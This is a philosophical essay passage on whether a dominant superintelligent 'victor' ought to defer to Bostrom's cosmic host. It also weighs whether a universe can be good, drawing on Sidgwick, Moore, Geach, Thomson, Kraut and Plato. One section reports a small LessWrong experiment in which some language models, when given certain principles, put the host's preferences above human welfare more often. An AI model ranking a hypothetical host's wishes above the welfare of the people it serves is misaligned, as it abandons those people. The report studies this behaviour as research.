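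A defender could say that the host's norms are more than the preferences of whoever is strongest, since Bostrom expects the host to have carried idealisation much further than we can. But a victor, or a group of victors, might remain cruel even after perfect reflection. Bostrom also suggests that if morality's function is to regulate and harmonise social life, a rule that does neither may not count as moral. That would exclude some rules, but not one that let X and Y live in harmony while they burned Z.

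### Does the host deserve deference?

Bostrom's appeal to ordinary duties avoids this difficulty. He imagines that you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several passengers who have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you want it shut and are strong enough to shut it. A guest may also have a duty to follow odd house rules, and a new immigrant may have a duty to obey laws that she thinks mildly harmful.

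The reason for leaving the window open would be at least as good if the other passengers were frail, so it does not depend on their strength. The example therefore supports considering the wishes of everyone affected, including Z, without giving special weight to those who dominate. House rules bind a guest because the house belongs to the person who makes them. She would not owe the same deference to burglars who had moved in while the family was away. So before deciding whether to defer to the cosmic host, we would need to know how it gained its position and what it wanted us to do.

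Bostrom can accept all this, because he says such reasons derive from moral reasons for deference and cooperation that many ethical theories recognise. These reasons may well justify some humility towards older civilisations. But they presuppose morality, so they cannot show that powerful agents create it by bargaining.

The remaining reason to defer to the host is that its members may know better. Bostrom asks why our species, with its idiosyncratic evolution and troubled history, should be a more reliable judge of moral truth than a typical member of the host, which knows vastly more than we do about nearly everything else. That is a fair challenge to human arrogance, but the members may have idiosyncratic origins and troubled histories too, and their knowledge of physics is evidence of moral knowledge only if something would have led them to moral facts. Someone who defers to them because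 they are probably right also assumes that some moral facts don't depend on what the members have agreed.

The advice is hard to follow in any case, because we don't know what the host thinks. Bostrom concedes that without direct communication we may have to work this out by thinking about morality ourselves. He suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to observers with different cultures and evolutionary origins. This exercise is sensible whether or not there is a host.

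### Norms, domination and some early tests

*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, follows an earlier post there that examines the assumptions behind the cosmic host. The earlier post distinguishes norms, which persist because several agents expect one another to comply, from domination, where a rule survives only because the strong can enforce it with almost no effort.

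By this definition, there are no norms between the victor and its subjects, however orderly the galaxy is. Hume similarly held that we could have no society with the powerless creatures he imagined, because society requires some equality. But the same arrangement can be a norm for some and domination for others. The division of 7 and 3 is a norm between X and Y, since each can make trouble for the other, but they lose nothing by imposing it on Z. Even if the members of the host have real norms among themselves, they may still dominate us.

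Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than us at discovering cosmic norms and understanding the reasons to follow them. The later LessWrong post ran a small experiment related to this idea. Language models wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Various models then chose between answers that put human welfare, reducing suffering or the host's preferences first. Gemini 3 Pro put the host's preferences first 18 per cent of the time. This rose to 35 per cent when the prompt included principles written for an AI that was 90 per cent confident in the host. The same principles changed Claude Opus 4.6's figure by only 3 percentage points.

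*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* warns that most of its results come from three runs, and that the models may be matching patterns in the text rather than reasoning about it. In one scenario, several models moved away from the host's preferences, apparently because the principles also prioritized preventing severe suffering. The tests show how certain models respond to certain instructions. They provide no evidence that cosmic norms exist, and little evidence about how a far more powerful agent would treat the weak.

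### Not knowing one's own rank

Powerful agents might protect the weak because they are unsure how powerful they are. X may have defeated everyone it has met and still be living in a simulation that somebody else could switch off. Bostrom lists this uncertainty about one's place in the cosmos among the things that could help a host agree on norms. It resembles John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it.

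Suppose X must choose between two rules before it knows which of three positions it will occupy. The power rule gives 7 units to the strongest agent, 3 to the next and none to the powerless one. The equal rule gives each agent 3⅓ units. If X is equally likely to occupy each position, it gets 3⅓ units on average under both rules, so if it only wants as many units as possible, it has no reason to prefer either rule.

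Humans usually would care. Bostrom observes that we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If the first few units matter more to X than later ones, it will prefer the equal rule. For example, if X's benefit is the square root of the units it receives, its expected benefit is 1.46 under the power rule and 1.83 under the equal rule.

But X's preference depends on how uncertain it is. Let *p* be the probability that X is the strongest, and let the other two positions be equally likely. With the square-root measure, X prefers the power rule once *p* is above about 54 per cent. If X simply wants more units, it prefers the power rule once *p* is above a third. An agent that has conquered a galaxy may be far more than 54 per cent sure that it is the strongest. Bostrom similarly says that some of humanity's prudential reasons for following the norms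 may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

Alexander tries to deal with this using counterfactual mugging. An agent that pays God after seeing heads would also keep to the rule it would have chosen before learning its rank. But somebody has to build X that way, or X has to commit itself while it is still uncertain of its rank. If X first considers the matter after winning, it has no selfish reason to honour a bargain it never made.

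It is also unclear how much X should imagine not knowing. According to Issawiki, two writers reached different conclusions from this kind of reasoning. Wei Dai inferred that we might care less about the enormous value lost if nobody uses the resources of space, while Karnofsky used it to give more weight to views that focus on the long term.

Some beings could not plausibly have been powerful. X might have been in Y's position if a battle had gone differently, but it is harder to make sense of X having been a hen, or of a hen with X's powers deciding what to do by predicting how X would treat hens. Rawls could put people behind the veil of ignorance regardless of what they actually knew, because he was using it to work out what fairness requires. A selfish agent has reason to go behind the veil only to the extent that it is actually uncertain about its position.

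### Everyone is weak somewhere

Almost every agent is weaker than some other agent, so almost every agent could gain from a rule that the strong must protect the weak. Suppose civilisations are ranked by power. Each would lose 1 unit by protecting those below it and gain 100 from being protected by those above it, because a strong civilisation can easily do things that would save a weak one. Under the rule, every civilisation in the middle gains 99 overall, the one at the bottom gains 100, and only the one at the top loses.

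If everyone knows how the civilisations rank in power, the rule that the stronger protect the weaker may collapse. The strongest civilisation has no selfish reason to protect any other. The second strongest then gets no protection from above, so it has no selfish reason to protect the third, and so on down the ranking.

Uncertainty can prevent this. Let *q* be the probability that a stronger civilisation exists and will protect the victor if, and only if, the victor protects those below it. Keeping the rule pays whenever

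*q* × 100 > 1,

so a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. This argument offers the commentator more than any other argument from bargaining, because the victor can probably never rule out a stronger civilisation, and sparing one small planet would cost it very little. Bostrom gives it a homely form. He says that one good reason to save a bumblebee that strays into your house is to cooperate with "the great unknown", and that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation working seems to justify some investment.

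However, *q* may be smaller than it looks. The stronger civilisation has to exist, find out or predict how the victor treats the weak, and reward it for treating them well. If the first has a 50 per cent chance, and the other two have a 10 per cent chance each given that the earlier conditions hold, *q* is 0.5 per cent. The victor would then expect to lose more than it gained by protecting us. A stronger civilisation might also prefer allies who waste nothing on the weak. If it were as likely to punish kindness as to reward it, and by as much, the two possibilities would cancel out.

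The wording of the rule also matters, because "protect weaker civilisations" would satisfy every civilisation in the hierarchy of power without protecting hens. Whoever drafts the rule needs a further reason to include beings that could never follow it. Bostrom says that a future with no concern for the weak seems much bleaker than one with some, and that this is a good reason to favour such concern. I agree, but it would persuade the victor only if the victor already cared how bleak the future was for others.

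## Is the goodness of the universe a coherent idea?

A future can be bleak for the people who live in it. It is less clear whether a future can be good or bleak in itself, but both sides of the dispute sometimes need to say that it can.

If the victor painlessly replaces us with a larger number of happier creatures, the commentator can't call this good for us, but he can still say that the victor brought about the good, because the universe now contains more happiness. Suppose the victor then reaches a galaxy where nothing has ever lived, and grinds it into perfect spheres though it could have filled it with happy creatures. Nobody is worse off, because those creatures never exist. A sceptic who still thinks something has gone badly wrong will probably say that the victor has left the universe worse than it might have been.

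Both are talking about cosmic goodness, meaning the goodness of the universe or its history as such. If that idea makes no sense, neither has made a meaningful claim about the victor.

### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907) modelled the idea of universal good on the good of a single life. A sensible person judges her good on the whole by comparing and combining the good and bad parts of her life, and she doesn't care less about a moment merely because it comes later. Sidgwick thought we form the idea of universal good in the same way, by combining the goods of all human beings, or of all creatures that can feel. He found it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to result from one than from the other. He concluded that a rational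 being ought to aim at good generally and not just at a part of it.

Sidgwick apologised for the phrase "the point of view of the universe" because the universe has no point of view. He only needs the idea of judging without favouring anyone. But it is open to question whether we can weigh harms and benefits across lives as we do within one life. A woman who has a tooth out on Monday enjoys the benefit herself on Tuesday. When one person suffers so that another can benefit, nobody has both experiences. John Rawls made this a standard objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Impartiality also doesn't guarantee that there is a universal good to aim at, because two people's goods would be equally important from the point of view of the universe if neither had any importance at all.

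If Sidgwick is right, lasting a long time does not make a civilisation good. Some writers in his day thought that an organism's well-being was just its tendency to preserve itself or its kind. Sidgwick replied that if all life were like its worst moments, he would judge any tendency to preserve it "unmitigatedly bad". He held that only desirable consciousness is ultimately good, so a victor that survived for a billion years in misery would add nothing good to the universe by surviving.

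### Worlds that nobody sees

Sidgwick thought it would be irrational to produce beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest world possible, a heap of filth. No human being will ever see either. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could do nothing more valuable, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

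Moore is using what he calls the method of absolute isolation. To find out whether something is good in itself, we imagine it existing alone and ask whether its existence would be good. If Moore is right about the beautiful world, its goodness can't consist in being good for anybody, because nobody exists in it.

Many people will suspect that they prefer the beautiful world only because they picture it, and so become its audience. Moore did not think unseen beauty was worth much. In his chapter *The Ideal* he says that by far the most valuable things are states of consciousness, chiefly affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. By *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. Regan (2003) defends Moore's most characteristic ideas about goodness in *How to Be a Moorean*, but remarks that philosophers now ridicule them more often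 than they defend them.

A different pair of worlds makes a better case for cosmic goodness. Suppose a billion creatures live in agony from birth to death in one world, a billion creatures live in joy in the other, and no creature exists in both. Nearly everyone would say that the agonised world is worse. But we can't point to anyone who would be better off if the joyful world existed instead, unless a creature can be better off existing than never having existed. If "better" always means "better for someone", it is hard to say what makes the joyful world better. Yet it seems absurd to conclude that neither world is better.

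Someone who rejects cosmic goodness can still say that life is dreadful for everyone in one world and wonderful for everyone in the other. Whether we also need to say that the second *world* is better depends partly on whether that claim means anything.

### Why "good" may need a noun

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach argues that we can't understand the word "good" unless we know which noun goes with it. He sorts adjectives by asking whether a phrase "splits up logically". "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red", so Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective. "This is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls adjectives like "big" attributive.

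Geach then imagines two people looking at a distant object. One can see that it is red but not what it is. The other is colour-blind but keen-sighted, and can see that it is a car. By combining what they see, they can work out that it is a red car. They couldn't work out that it was a *good* car in the same way, with one seeing that it was good and the other that it was a car. We have to know that something is a car before we can tell whether it is good, because a good car and a good stomach have almost nothing in common. He concludes that nothing is simply good or bad, and that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so".

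"A good universe" contains a noun, but Geach also thinks that the noun has to supply a standard, and some nouns don't. Someone who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity can't really know what "good hygrometer" means. Geach thinks that "event" is too empty a word to supply a standard. Caesar's murder harmed him as a living organism, but it suited his wish for people to worship him as a god, and his killers acted well or badly in committing it. Geach thinks it would be senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad *event*.

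"Universe" looks just as empty. The word means everything there is, but its meaning doesn't include what everything is supposed to do. "A good future" is easier to understand in conversation because we usually know whose future the speaker has in mind. For example, a hot, wet century might be a good future for mosquitoes. If the commentator says that the victor will bring about a good future, but not for anyone in particular, Geach would say that he has removed what gave the phrase its meaning.

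Oddly, Geach himself says in a footnote that we should expect "a good world" from a good Creator. Perhaps he thought that a world with a maker has a standard, just as a car does. This would give "good world" a meaning, but it would not help the commentator. If the victor made a universe to hold perfect spheres, one full of perfect spheres would be good by its maker's standard, even if a few miserable creatures were trapped inside it.

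*Good and Evil* has defenders, including Danielsson, who examined several objections to Geach's claim fifty years later and rejected them. But as *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* points out, Geach never explains what it means for a phrase to split up logically, so readers have to work it out from his examples. The flea example may also help his opponents. Although "big" needs a noun, a small elephant is bigger than a big flea whatever we call them, because both have a size that we can measure. Similarly, one world could be better than another even if "good" needs a noun. Geach could reply that "better" isn't like "bigger", because it makes no sense to ask whether a good knife is better than a bad poem unless we say in what respect. The defender of cosmic goodness therefore has to say in what respect the joyful world is better. He could answer that things go better for its inhabitants,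 which is intelligible but relies on what is good *for* them.

### Thomson on good events

Judith Jarvis Thomson extended Geach's argument to whole theories of ethics. Almotahari and Hosein (2014) explain in *Is anything just plain good?* that she starts from the fact that a good tennis player who also plays chess may be a bad chess player. If "good tennis player" meant "good, and a tennis player", any good tennis player who played chess would have to be a good chess player. Thomson inferred that there is no such property as simply being good. In *Thomson on goodness*, Lenman (2018) summarizes her as holding that things are only good in some way or respect, for instance at football or baking.

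Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, argues against consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will make the world best. She grants that the view is very attractive. Acting makes the world go differently from how it would otherwise have gone, so it seems natural to ask which way would be better. But she thinks the consequentialist then has to say which events are good. When one team beats another in the football final, the winner's fans say "That's good" and the loser's fans say "That's bad", and she can't see how anyone could settle who is right. The victor's conquest of the galaxy raises the same difficulty. It was good for the victor and bad for its rivals, and it is unclear what else there is to find out about whether it was good.

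A sport may be too easy an example, so Thomson considers a shooting. Alfred shoots at Bertha in self-defense and misses, and Bertha goes on to murder him. Her survival is good for her and bad for him, but Thomson says it is not at all clear how we could decide whether it is just plain good.

Thomson's consequentialist opponents can reply that Bertha's survival was good considered by itself but had a terrible effect, so the world would have been better without it. People say similar things about rain that fills a reservoir and then causes a flood. Thomson has shown that it is hard to judge events one at a time, but not that we can't compare a world of agony with a world of joy.

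### Could "good" have a second use?

Another reply is that one word can work in two ways. Almotahari and Hosein give the example of "famous". Jones may be a famous stamp collector without being famous, but Muhammad Ali is just plain famous. Similarly, "good" might sometimes work without a noun, even if it usually needs one. Some critics of Geach say, for instance, that a person can call a nuclear missile bad without meaning that it is faulty.

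Thomson replied that we can say what being famous is (being well known), but nobody can say what being just plain good is. Moore would have agreed that nobody can, because he held that goodness is simple and can't be analysed. Almotahari and Hosein add that we may not be able to analyse truth or existence either, yet we don't conclude that those words are unintelligible. Geach or Thomson could also supply the missing words by saying that the missile is bad *for* the people it is aimed at.

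If English has no suitable word, philosophers could make one up. They could introduce "good*" for the property they have in mind, as physicists introduce technical terms when ordinary ones won't do. Almotahari and Hosein think that neither reply is enough, and offer a new argument:

1. If there is such a property as being just plain good, we can think about it.
2. If we can think about it, we can express it by saying things such as "Pleasure is good".
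3. If we can express it in that way, we can also express it by putting "good" before a noun, as in "Pleasure is a good feeling".
4. But "good" never expresses it before a noun.

It follows that there is no such property. To support the second step, they observe that consequentialists justify their choices by saying that some state of affairs is good, so the idea can't be entirely absent from the language.

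The third step is doubtful, because some adjectives can't go before a noun. We can say that a child is asleep, but not that she is an asleep child, and nobody concludes that being asleep isn't a property. Almotahari and Hosein could reply that "good" often goes before nouns, so their opponents should explain why it loses this one meaning there. That is a fair demand, but even if their opponents can't meet it, their failure may be better evidence about English than about the two worlds. A person who spoke no language could still be horrified by the agonised world and want to prevent it.

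### Is "good for" enough?

Richard Kraut, in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), argues against absolute goodness without relying on grammar. He accepts that we can understand what "good, period" means, but calls absolute goodness an "illusory and insidious category of practical thought". In her review of the book, Arpaly (2013) reports that he compares it to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They stopped believing in phlogiston because oxygen better explained everything it was supposed to explain. Kraut thinks that what is good for someone, and what is good of its kind, can similarly explain whatever absolute goodness is supposed to explain.

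Kraut tests this on pain. A bad headache is bad for the woman who has it, and that gives her doctor a good reason to give her an aspirin. If the headache is also bad absolutely, and this gives the doctor a second reason, it seems wrong to count the same headache twice. But if it gives the doctor no further reason, its absolute badness seems to serve no purpose. Kraut calls this the problem of double value.

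A follower of Sidgwick can reply that the badness of the agonised world might consist in how bad life is for each creature in it, so nothing is counted twice. Similarly, a pile of stones has no weight beyond that of its stones, but the total is still useful to know before loading them onto a cart. This answers the charge of double counting, but it assumes that what is bad for different creatures adds up as weights do.

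Moore would have said that Kraut has this backwards, because he thought that "good for" makes sense only in terms of absolute goodness. In his chapter *Hedonism* he argues that a man can own a good thing, such as a pleasure, but can't own its goodness. So when a man speaks of "my own good", he can mean only that his having the thing is good absolutely. Everyone else then has as much reason as he does to want him to have it. If Moore is right, anyone who says that conquering the galaxy was good for the victor implies that the victor's having the galaxy was good absolutely, and that the victims had a reason to want the victor to win.

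That is very hard to believe, and Moore seems to have misunderstood "good for". "Chocolate is bad for dogs" means that chocolate harms dogs, not that dogs own some chocolate that is bad absolutely. Similarly, conquest can benefit the victor without being good in any other sense. Moore was attacking Sidgwick, who allowed that an egoist could refuse to call his own happiness part of universal good. The victor could do the same. Moore thinks this would be self-contradictory, but the victor only has to say that it cares about its own happiness and not about the universe's.

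Kraut also has a moral objection. He describes a mother who teaches her talented son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, period, and never asks whether it is good for him or anyone else. Kraut finds her chilly, and he says the same of a doctor who crusades against pain but doesn't care whether pain is bad for his patients. The same objection would apply, on a much larger scale, to a victor that replaced us with happier creatures to improve the universe.

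Arpaly doubts that belief in absolute goodness makes the mother chilly. We expect parents and doctors to care especially about particular people, but the same woman seems quite normal if we think of her simply as someone who proves theorems because they are worth proving. Orsi (2013), in *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness*, likewise argues that someone who cares about absolute value need not treat people impersonally. Even if all such people were chilly, absolute goodness might still exist, and it would just be a bad idea for parents, doctors and galactic rulers to think only about it.

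Arpaly raises a more serious difficulty when she asks why it matters that people get what is good for them. Crabgrass can flourish too, and hardly anyone thinks it matters whether it does. If all we can say is that some things are good for people and others are good for crabgrass, we haven't said why a ruler should prefer people. Kraut thinks killing a person is worse than killing a mouse because the person's life is richer, so she loses more by dying, though the harm to the mouse still counts. This makes sense of our treatment of mice, but it is alarming if the victor's life is as much richer than ours as ours is than a mouse's. Kraut thinks controlled experiments on mice are justified when they save human lives, and the victor could offer the same justification for experiments on us.

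### Reasons to favour a universe

We may be able to talk about good universes without supposing that goodness is a mysterious property. In *The Definition of Good* (1947), A. C. Ewing proposed that the good is whatever it is fitting to favour, for instance by choosing, wanting or admiring it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a related "buck-passing" account, on which to call something good is to say that it has other features that give us reasons to favour it. On this account, the joyful world's joy gives us a reason to prefer it. We call the world good because it has that feature, and its goodness adds no further reason.

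Suppose you must press one of two buttons. One will create the joyful world and the other the agonised one, and you will never see either. You plainly have a reason to press the first, and an account of this kind lets you express that reason by saying that the joyful world is better. You don't need a noun that sets a standard for worlds, because you are choosing what to bring about, not judging how well a world performs its function. Kraut accepts that people may call a state of affairs good if they mean only that there are reasons to bring it about. He even tries to accommodate Moore's uninhabited worlds. He says one world can be better than another without having more of a property called goodness, as one box can be larger than another without our positing a property of largeness. Arpaly finds the box comparison confusing and thinks Kraut would do better to talk only about reasons.

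One problem with this approach is that people have different reasons. If two fathers each have a child drowning in the sea, each has a reason to want his own child saved first. If reasons for favouring something are relative to the person, "good" will mean one thing when we say it and another when the victor says it. To recover cosmic goodness, we have to consider only the reasons that anyone would have, whatever their attachments. Joy and agony seem to give such reasons, but a follower of Hume will deny this. He thinks that reasons depend on desires, so a victor who wanted only spheres might have no reason to care about joy or agony.

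Powerful agents can also create reasons. Suppose the victor threatens to torture everyone who isn't sincerely pleased that the galaxy is full of spheres. Everyone now has a strong reason to be pleased. If whatever we have reason to favour is good, the victor has made its spheres good by threatening us, and might has made right. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a similar case in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), where a demon will punish people unless they admire him. The natural reply is that these are the wrong kind of reason. The threat makes it useful to admire the demon without making him admirable. Philosophers still disagree about how to distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind in general. It is fairly easy in the victor's case, because our reason to be pleased comes from the threat and would disappear with it, even if the spheres stayed the same.

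So the sceptic and the commentator can probably keep a modest version of cosmic goodness if they agree that some reasons apply to everyone. They will then argue about what those reasons are. To justify praising the victor for replacing us, the commentator has to show that everyone, including us, has more reason to favour the new creatures' happiness than to oppose our deaths.

### Cosmic purpose

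People who ask whether the universe is good often want to know whether it has a purpose, but these are separate questions. Something can have value without a purpose, as a sunset can be beautiful even if nobody intended it. A purpose would supply the standard that Geach thought "good" requires, since a universe with a function could perform it well or badly. But a universe that performed its function well would be good in the way that a well-run battery farm is. The farm is not a good place for the hens, and we could still ask whether the universe's purpose was worth serving.

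The Canadian philosopher John Leslie argues in *Value and Existence* (1979) that the world exists because it is good that it should. He thinks the ethical need for a good world may be enough to bring one about, without a creator who recognizes the need and acts on it. He traces the idea to Plato, who says in the *Republic* that the Good gives things their being. In *Infinite Minds* (2001), Leslie suggests that reality consists of infinitely many divine minds, each thinking of everything worth thinking about, and that our universe is one of the things they think of.

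The obvious objection is that we never see an ethical need produce anything by itself. Famine victims need food, but they get it only if someone sends it. Leslie can reply that the need for a whole good reality might succeed where smaller needs conflict and fail. But his theory makes goodness powerful, which is the reverse of the claim that might makes right, and it gives us no reason to expect the victor to be kind. Leslie has to explain how a reality that exists because it is good can contain plagues and massacres, and any explanation he gives will also cover a cruel victor.

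Thomas Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) is more tentative. Nagel doubts that physics and natural selection alone can explain consciousness, reason and our knowledge of value. He suggests that nature may also contain teleological laws, which make matter more likely to develop towards certain results without anyone planning them. On this view, the universe tends to produce creatures for whom things can be good or bad, and who can recognise this.

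Nagel accepts Street's argument that Darwinian evolution would not have led us to moral facts, but he is more confident of the moral facts than of the purely Darwinian account, so he concludes that this account is incomplete. If nature tends to produce minds that recognise value, the victor's mind might be one of them, which gives the commentator support he lacked before. But the victor might recognise value without acting on it. Human minds are presumably products of the same laws, and people who recognised that slavery was cruel went on owning slaves.

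Philip Goff argues in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) that physics gives evidence of purpose. Some numbers in the laws of physics, such as the strength of the force speeding up the universe's expansion, apparently had to fall within a very narrow range for life to be possible. Goff thinks this would be an incredible coincidence if nothing favoured life. But he also thinks the world contains far too much suffering to have been made by an all-powerful and loving God, so he considers other sources of purpose. These include a designer with limited powers, impersonal laws with goals built into them, and a conscious universe that set its own numbers to make valuable things possible.

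If Goff is right, whatever gave the universe its purpose was powerful and, at least to some extent, aimed at the good. But he can't use its power as evidence of its goodness, because he defends its goodness by supposing that its power is limited. A being that could have prevented all the suffering and didn't would seem much less kind. The victor also wouldn't inherit that being's aims just by being a product of the universe, since the universe produced smallpox too.

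Tim Mulgan, in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), argues that the universe may have a purpose in which human beings don't matter. He thinks theists have good arguments for a cosmic purpose, and atheists have good arguments against a God who cares about us, including the amount of suffering and the vast size of the universe. He combines the two and suggests that the universe might exist for the sake of beings far superior to us, or of something that has nothing to do with living creatures.

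Mulgan's view separates serving the cosmic purpose from being good for us, which the commentator usually treats as the same thing. The victor might serve that purpose perfectly, and doing so might require our extinction. Even if the victor did serve it, that would not settle whether anybody ought to help. A hen that learned the farm's purpose was to produce meat would have no reason to put on weight. Someone who thinks that a cosmic purpose has more authority than a farmer's must explain why, and if the answer is that the purpose is good, they are relying on cosmic goodness again.

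### Infinite worlds

Even people who are willing to add up the good and bad in the universe face a problem if there is an infinite amount of either. Moore comes close to this problem when he discusses how we can know what we ought to do. He says we can calculate the effects of our actions only for a fairly short time, so we have to assume that their effects in the infinite future will not reverse the balance of good and bad. He adds that nobody has yet justified this assumption.

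The problem is worse if space is infinite and much the same everywhere, as Bostrom thinks it may be. Suppose there are infinitely many happy civilisations and each adds 1 unit of value, so the total is infinite. It stays infinite whether the victor fills its own galaxy with hospitals and adds 1,000 units, or builds torture chambers and subtracts 1,000. So if the best outcome is the one with the greatest total, no outcome is better than any other. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis", because someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

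If there is an infinite amount of bad as well as good, there may be no total. Suppose infinitely many galaxies are worth +1 each and infinitely many are worth −1. If we count one good galaxy, then one bad galaxy, and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. It grows without limit if we count two good galaxies for every bad one, and falls without limit if we count two bad ones for every good one. Each method eventually counts every galaxy exactly once. We could choose to count outwards from the earth, but it is hard to see why the goodness of the universe should depend on how far things are from here.

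Outcomes may still be comparable. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan suggested in *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory* (1997) comparing two worlds region by region. Roughly, one world is better if it contains more value in every large enough region. Suppose the victor's choice between hospitals and torture chambers affects only its own galaxy. Then every region big enough to contain that galaxy will have 2,000 more units of value if the victor chooses hospitals. By this test, hospitals are better, though both totals are infinite. The sceptic can still complain that the victor has made the universe worse, as long as she means worse than it would otherwise have been.

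Comparisons become much harder when an agent's acts affect infinitely many people. James Cain described such a case in *Infinite Utility* (1995), which is adapted here to the victor. Infinitely many immortal people are spread evenly through space, all blissfully happy. The victor's empire starts in one place and expands at a constant speed for ever, and everyone it reaches is in agony from then on. At any moment, the empire has reached only a finite number of people, and infinitely many are still happy. If we judge the universe one moment at a time, it is always overwhelmingly good, even though every person will be happy for a limited time and then suffer for eternity.

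This universe would appall most people, because it is dreadful for everyone in it. Someone who wants to call it good on the whole has to explain why we should add up moments rather than lives. The case doesn't prove that cosmic goodness is incoherent, since we could decide to add up lives. But we can be much surer that the empire is terrible for each of its victims than of how good or bad the universe is.

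### If the idea fails

If Geach is right that "a good universe" is meaningless, then it is meaningless for the commentator to call the victor's universe good or for the sceptic to call it bad. If Kraut is right that the idea makes sense but nothing is good or bad absolutely, then both claims are false. Either way, the two claims fail together, so neither side can treat the other's failure as a victory. A sceptic who argues that cosmic goodness is nonsense can't also object that the victor's universe would be bad.

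Calling the universe neutral, in the sense that its good and bad parts cancel out, also assumes a scale of value, because a value of zero is a point on that scale. If there is no such scale, the universe can't be neutral in this sense, just as a number has no temperature and so can't be lukewarm.

The torture chambers would still be terrible for the people inside them. Geach, Thomson and Kraut all allow that things can be good or bad for someone, and Kraut thinks this can be objective, so the victor couldn't make torture good for us by deciding that it was. If the victor killed us all and replaced us, our deaths would still be terrible for us, and nobody could excuse them by saying that the universe had improved. The commentator could still say that the victor would be good for us, but he would need evidence about how it was likely to treat us and could no longer appeal to its service to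 the cosmos.

The sceptic too would have to give up a claim, that the victor made the universe worse by grinding the lifeless galaxy into spheres. The victor harmed nobody there, and the happy creatures who might have lived there were not deprived of anything, because they never existed.

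## Can a powerful agent be judged without a cosmic standard?

Even if nobody can say that the victor has made the universe worse, its victims will still want to say that it *wronged* them. This means more than that it harmed them, since a falling tree can harm someone without wronging them. The victor might answer that right and wrong are rules people enforce on one another, and that nobody can enforce such rules on it.

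People may argue with the victor for different reasons. A woman who finds a burglar in her kitchen could try to show that he has no right to her silver, to talk him into leaving, or to explain to her neighbours why she hit him. If he is too drunk to listen, she can't talk him into leaving, but he still has no right to the silver and she may still have been right to hit him. An argument that fails to persuade the victor might likewise still refute the victor's claims or justify our resistance.

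### Socrates and Thrasymachus

Thrasymachus calls justice the advantage of the stronger, but he also calls it the advantage of someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these descriptions conflict when the agent is the strongest. By the second description, the tyrant he admires is unjust, so Thrasymachus does not quite deny that there is a standard above power. His real challenge is the claim that a strong and clever agent has no reason to be just.

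In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates gives several replies to the claim that might makes right. Plato had in mind human tyrants, who make mistakes and need helpers, so he did not consider whether the replies would hold for an agent that rarely makes mistakes and needs no partners.

Socrates first gets Thrasymachus to agree that subjects act justly when they obey their rulers, and that rulers sometimes give orders that damage their own interests. Obeying such an order would be just, because the ruler gave it, and also unjust, because it harms the ruler. Another guest, Cleitophon, suggests that by justice Thrasymachus meant whatever the stronger *believes* to be to his advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this and says that a ruler in the strict sense never errs, just as someone who gets a sum wrong is not at that moment an arithmetician.

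The victor comes close to being this ideal ruler, so the contradiction would seldom arise in practice. But if it once orders its subjects to melt down a moon that it later needs, they obey it without benefiting it. Even one such mistake in a million years is enough for Socrates's reply to refute the definition. The victor can escape this refutation by accepting Cleitophon's suggestion, but that gives it no more reason than before to treat anyone well.

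Socrates then turns the idea of a ruler in the strict sense against Thrasymachus. A doctor, as a doctor, heals the sick, and earning fees is a separate skill. A ship's captain looks after the sailors. Socrates concludes that every craft serves whatever it works on, so a ruler, as a ruler, serves his subjects. Thrasymachus answers that shepherds do not fatten sheep for the good of the sheep. Socrates insists that the shepherd's craft serves only the good of the flock, and that selling the sheep is a separate craft.

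Thrasymachus has the better of this exchange, because hunting and poisoning are crafts too, and they don't serve their victims. If ruling by definition serves the ruled, the victor can say that it is farming us rather than ruling us. But part of the reply survives. Geach thought "good" needs a noun that supplies a standard, and "ruler" is such a noun, since we know roughly what people want rulers for. We can therefore call the victor a bad ruler without appealing to a cosmic standard, though the victor need not care.

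Socrates next observes that experts do not try to outdo one another. A musician tuning a lyre wants the strings exactly as tight as any other good musician would, whereas an unjust man wants more than everybody. Socrates concludes, rather quickly, that the just man is the wise one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some of these steps are doubtful, but they challenge Thrasymachus's assumption that one person's gain must be another's loss. For example, a doctor can cure a patient without making anyone else ill. This point might matter to a victor that wanted knowledge or music, since it could have them without taking ours. But a victor that wanted every planet to be a perfect sphere would compete with us for the earth.

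Socrates says that even a gang of thieves could not act together if its members wronged one another. This argument may apply even to a victor that seems to act alone. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so an order could take 100,000 years to arrive. The victor would probably have to govern through copies or deputies that could rely on one another in the meantime, and they might need something like justice among themselves. But just as thieves can share their loot fairly and still rob others, the deputies could treat one another fairly and still grind up the earth.

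Socrates thinks that injustice also sets a single person at odds with himself. A human tyrant may well be torn between greed and shame, but a victor with one aim and no shame has no such conflict.

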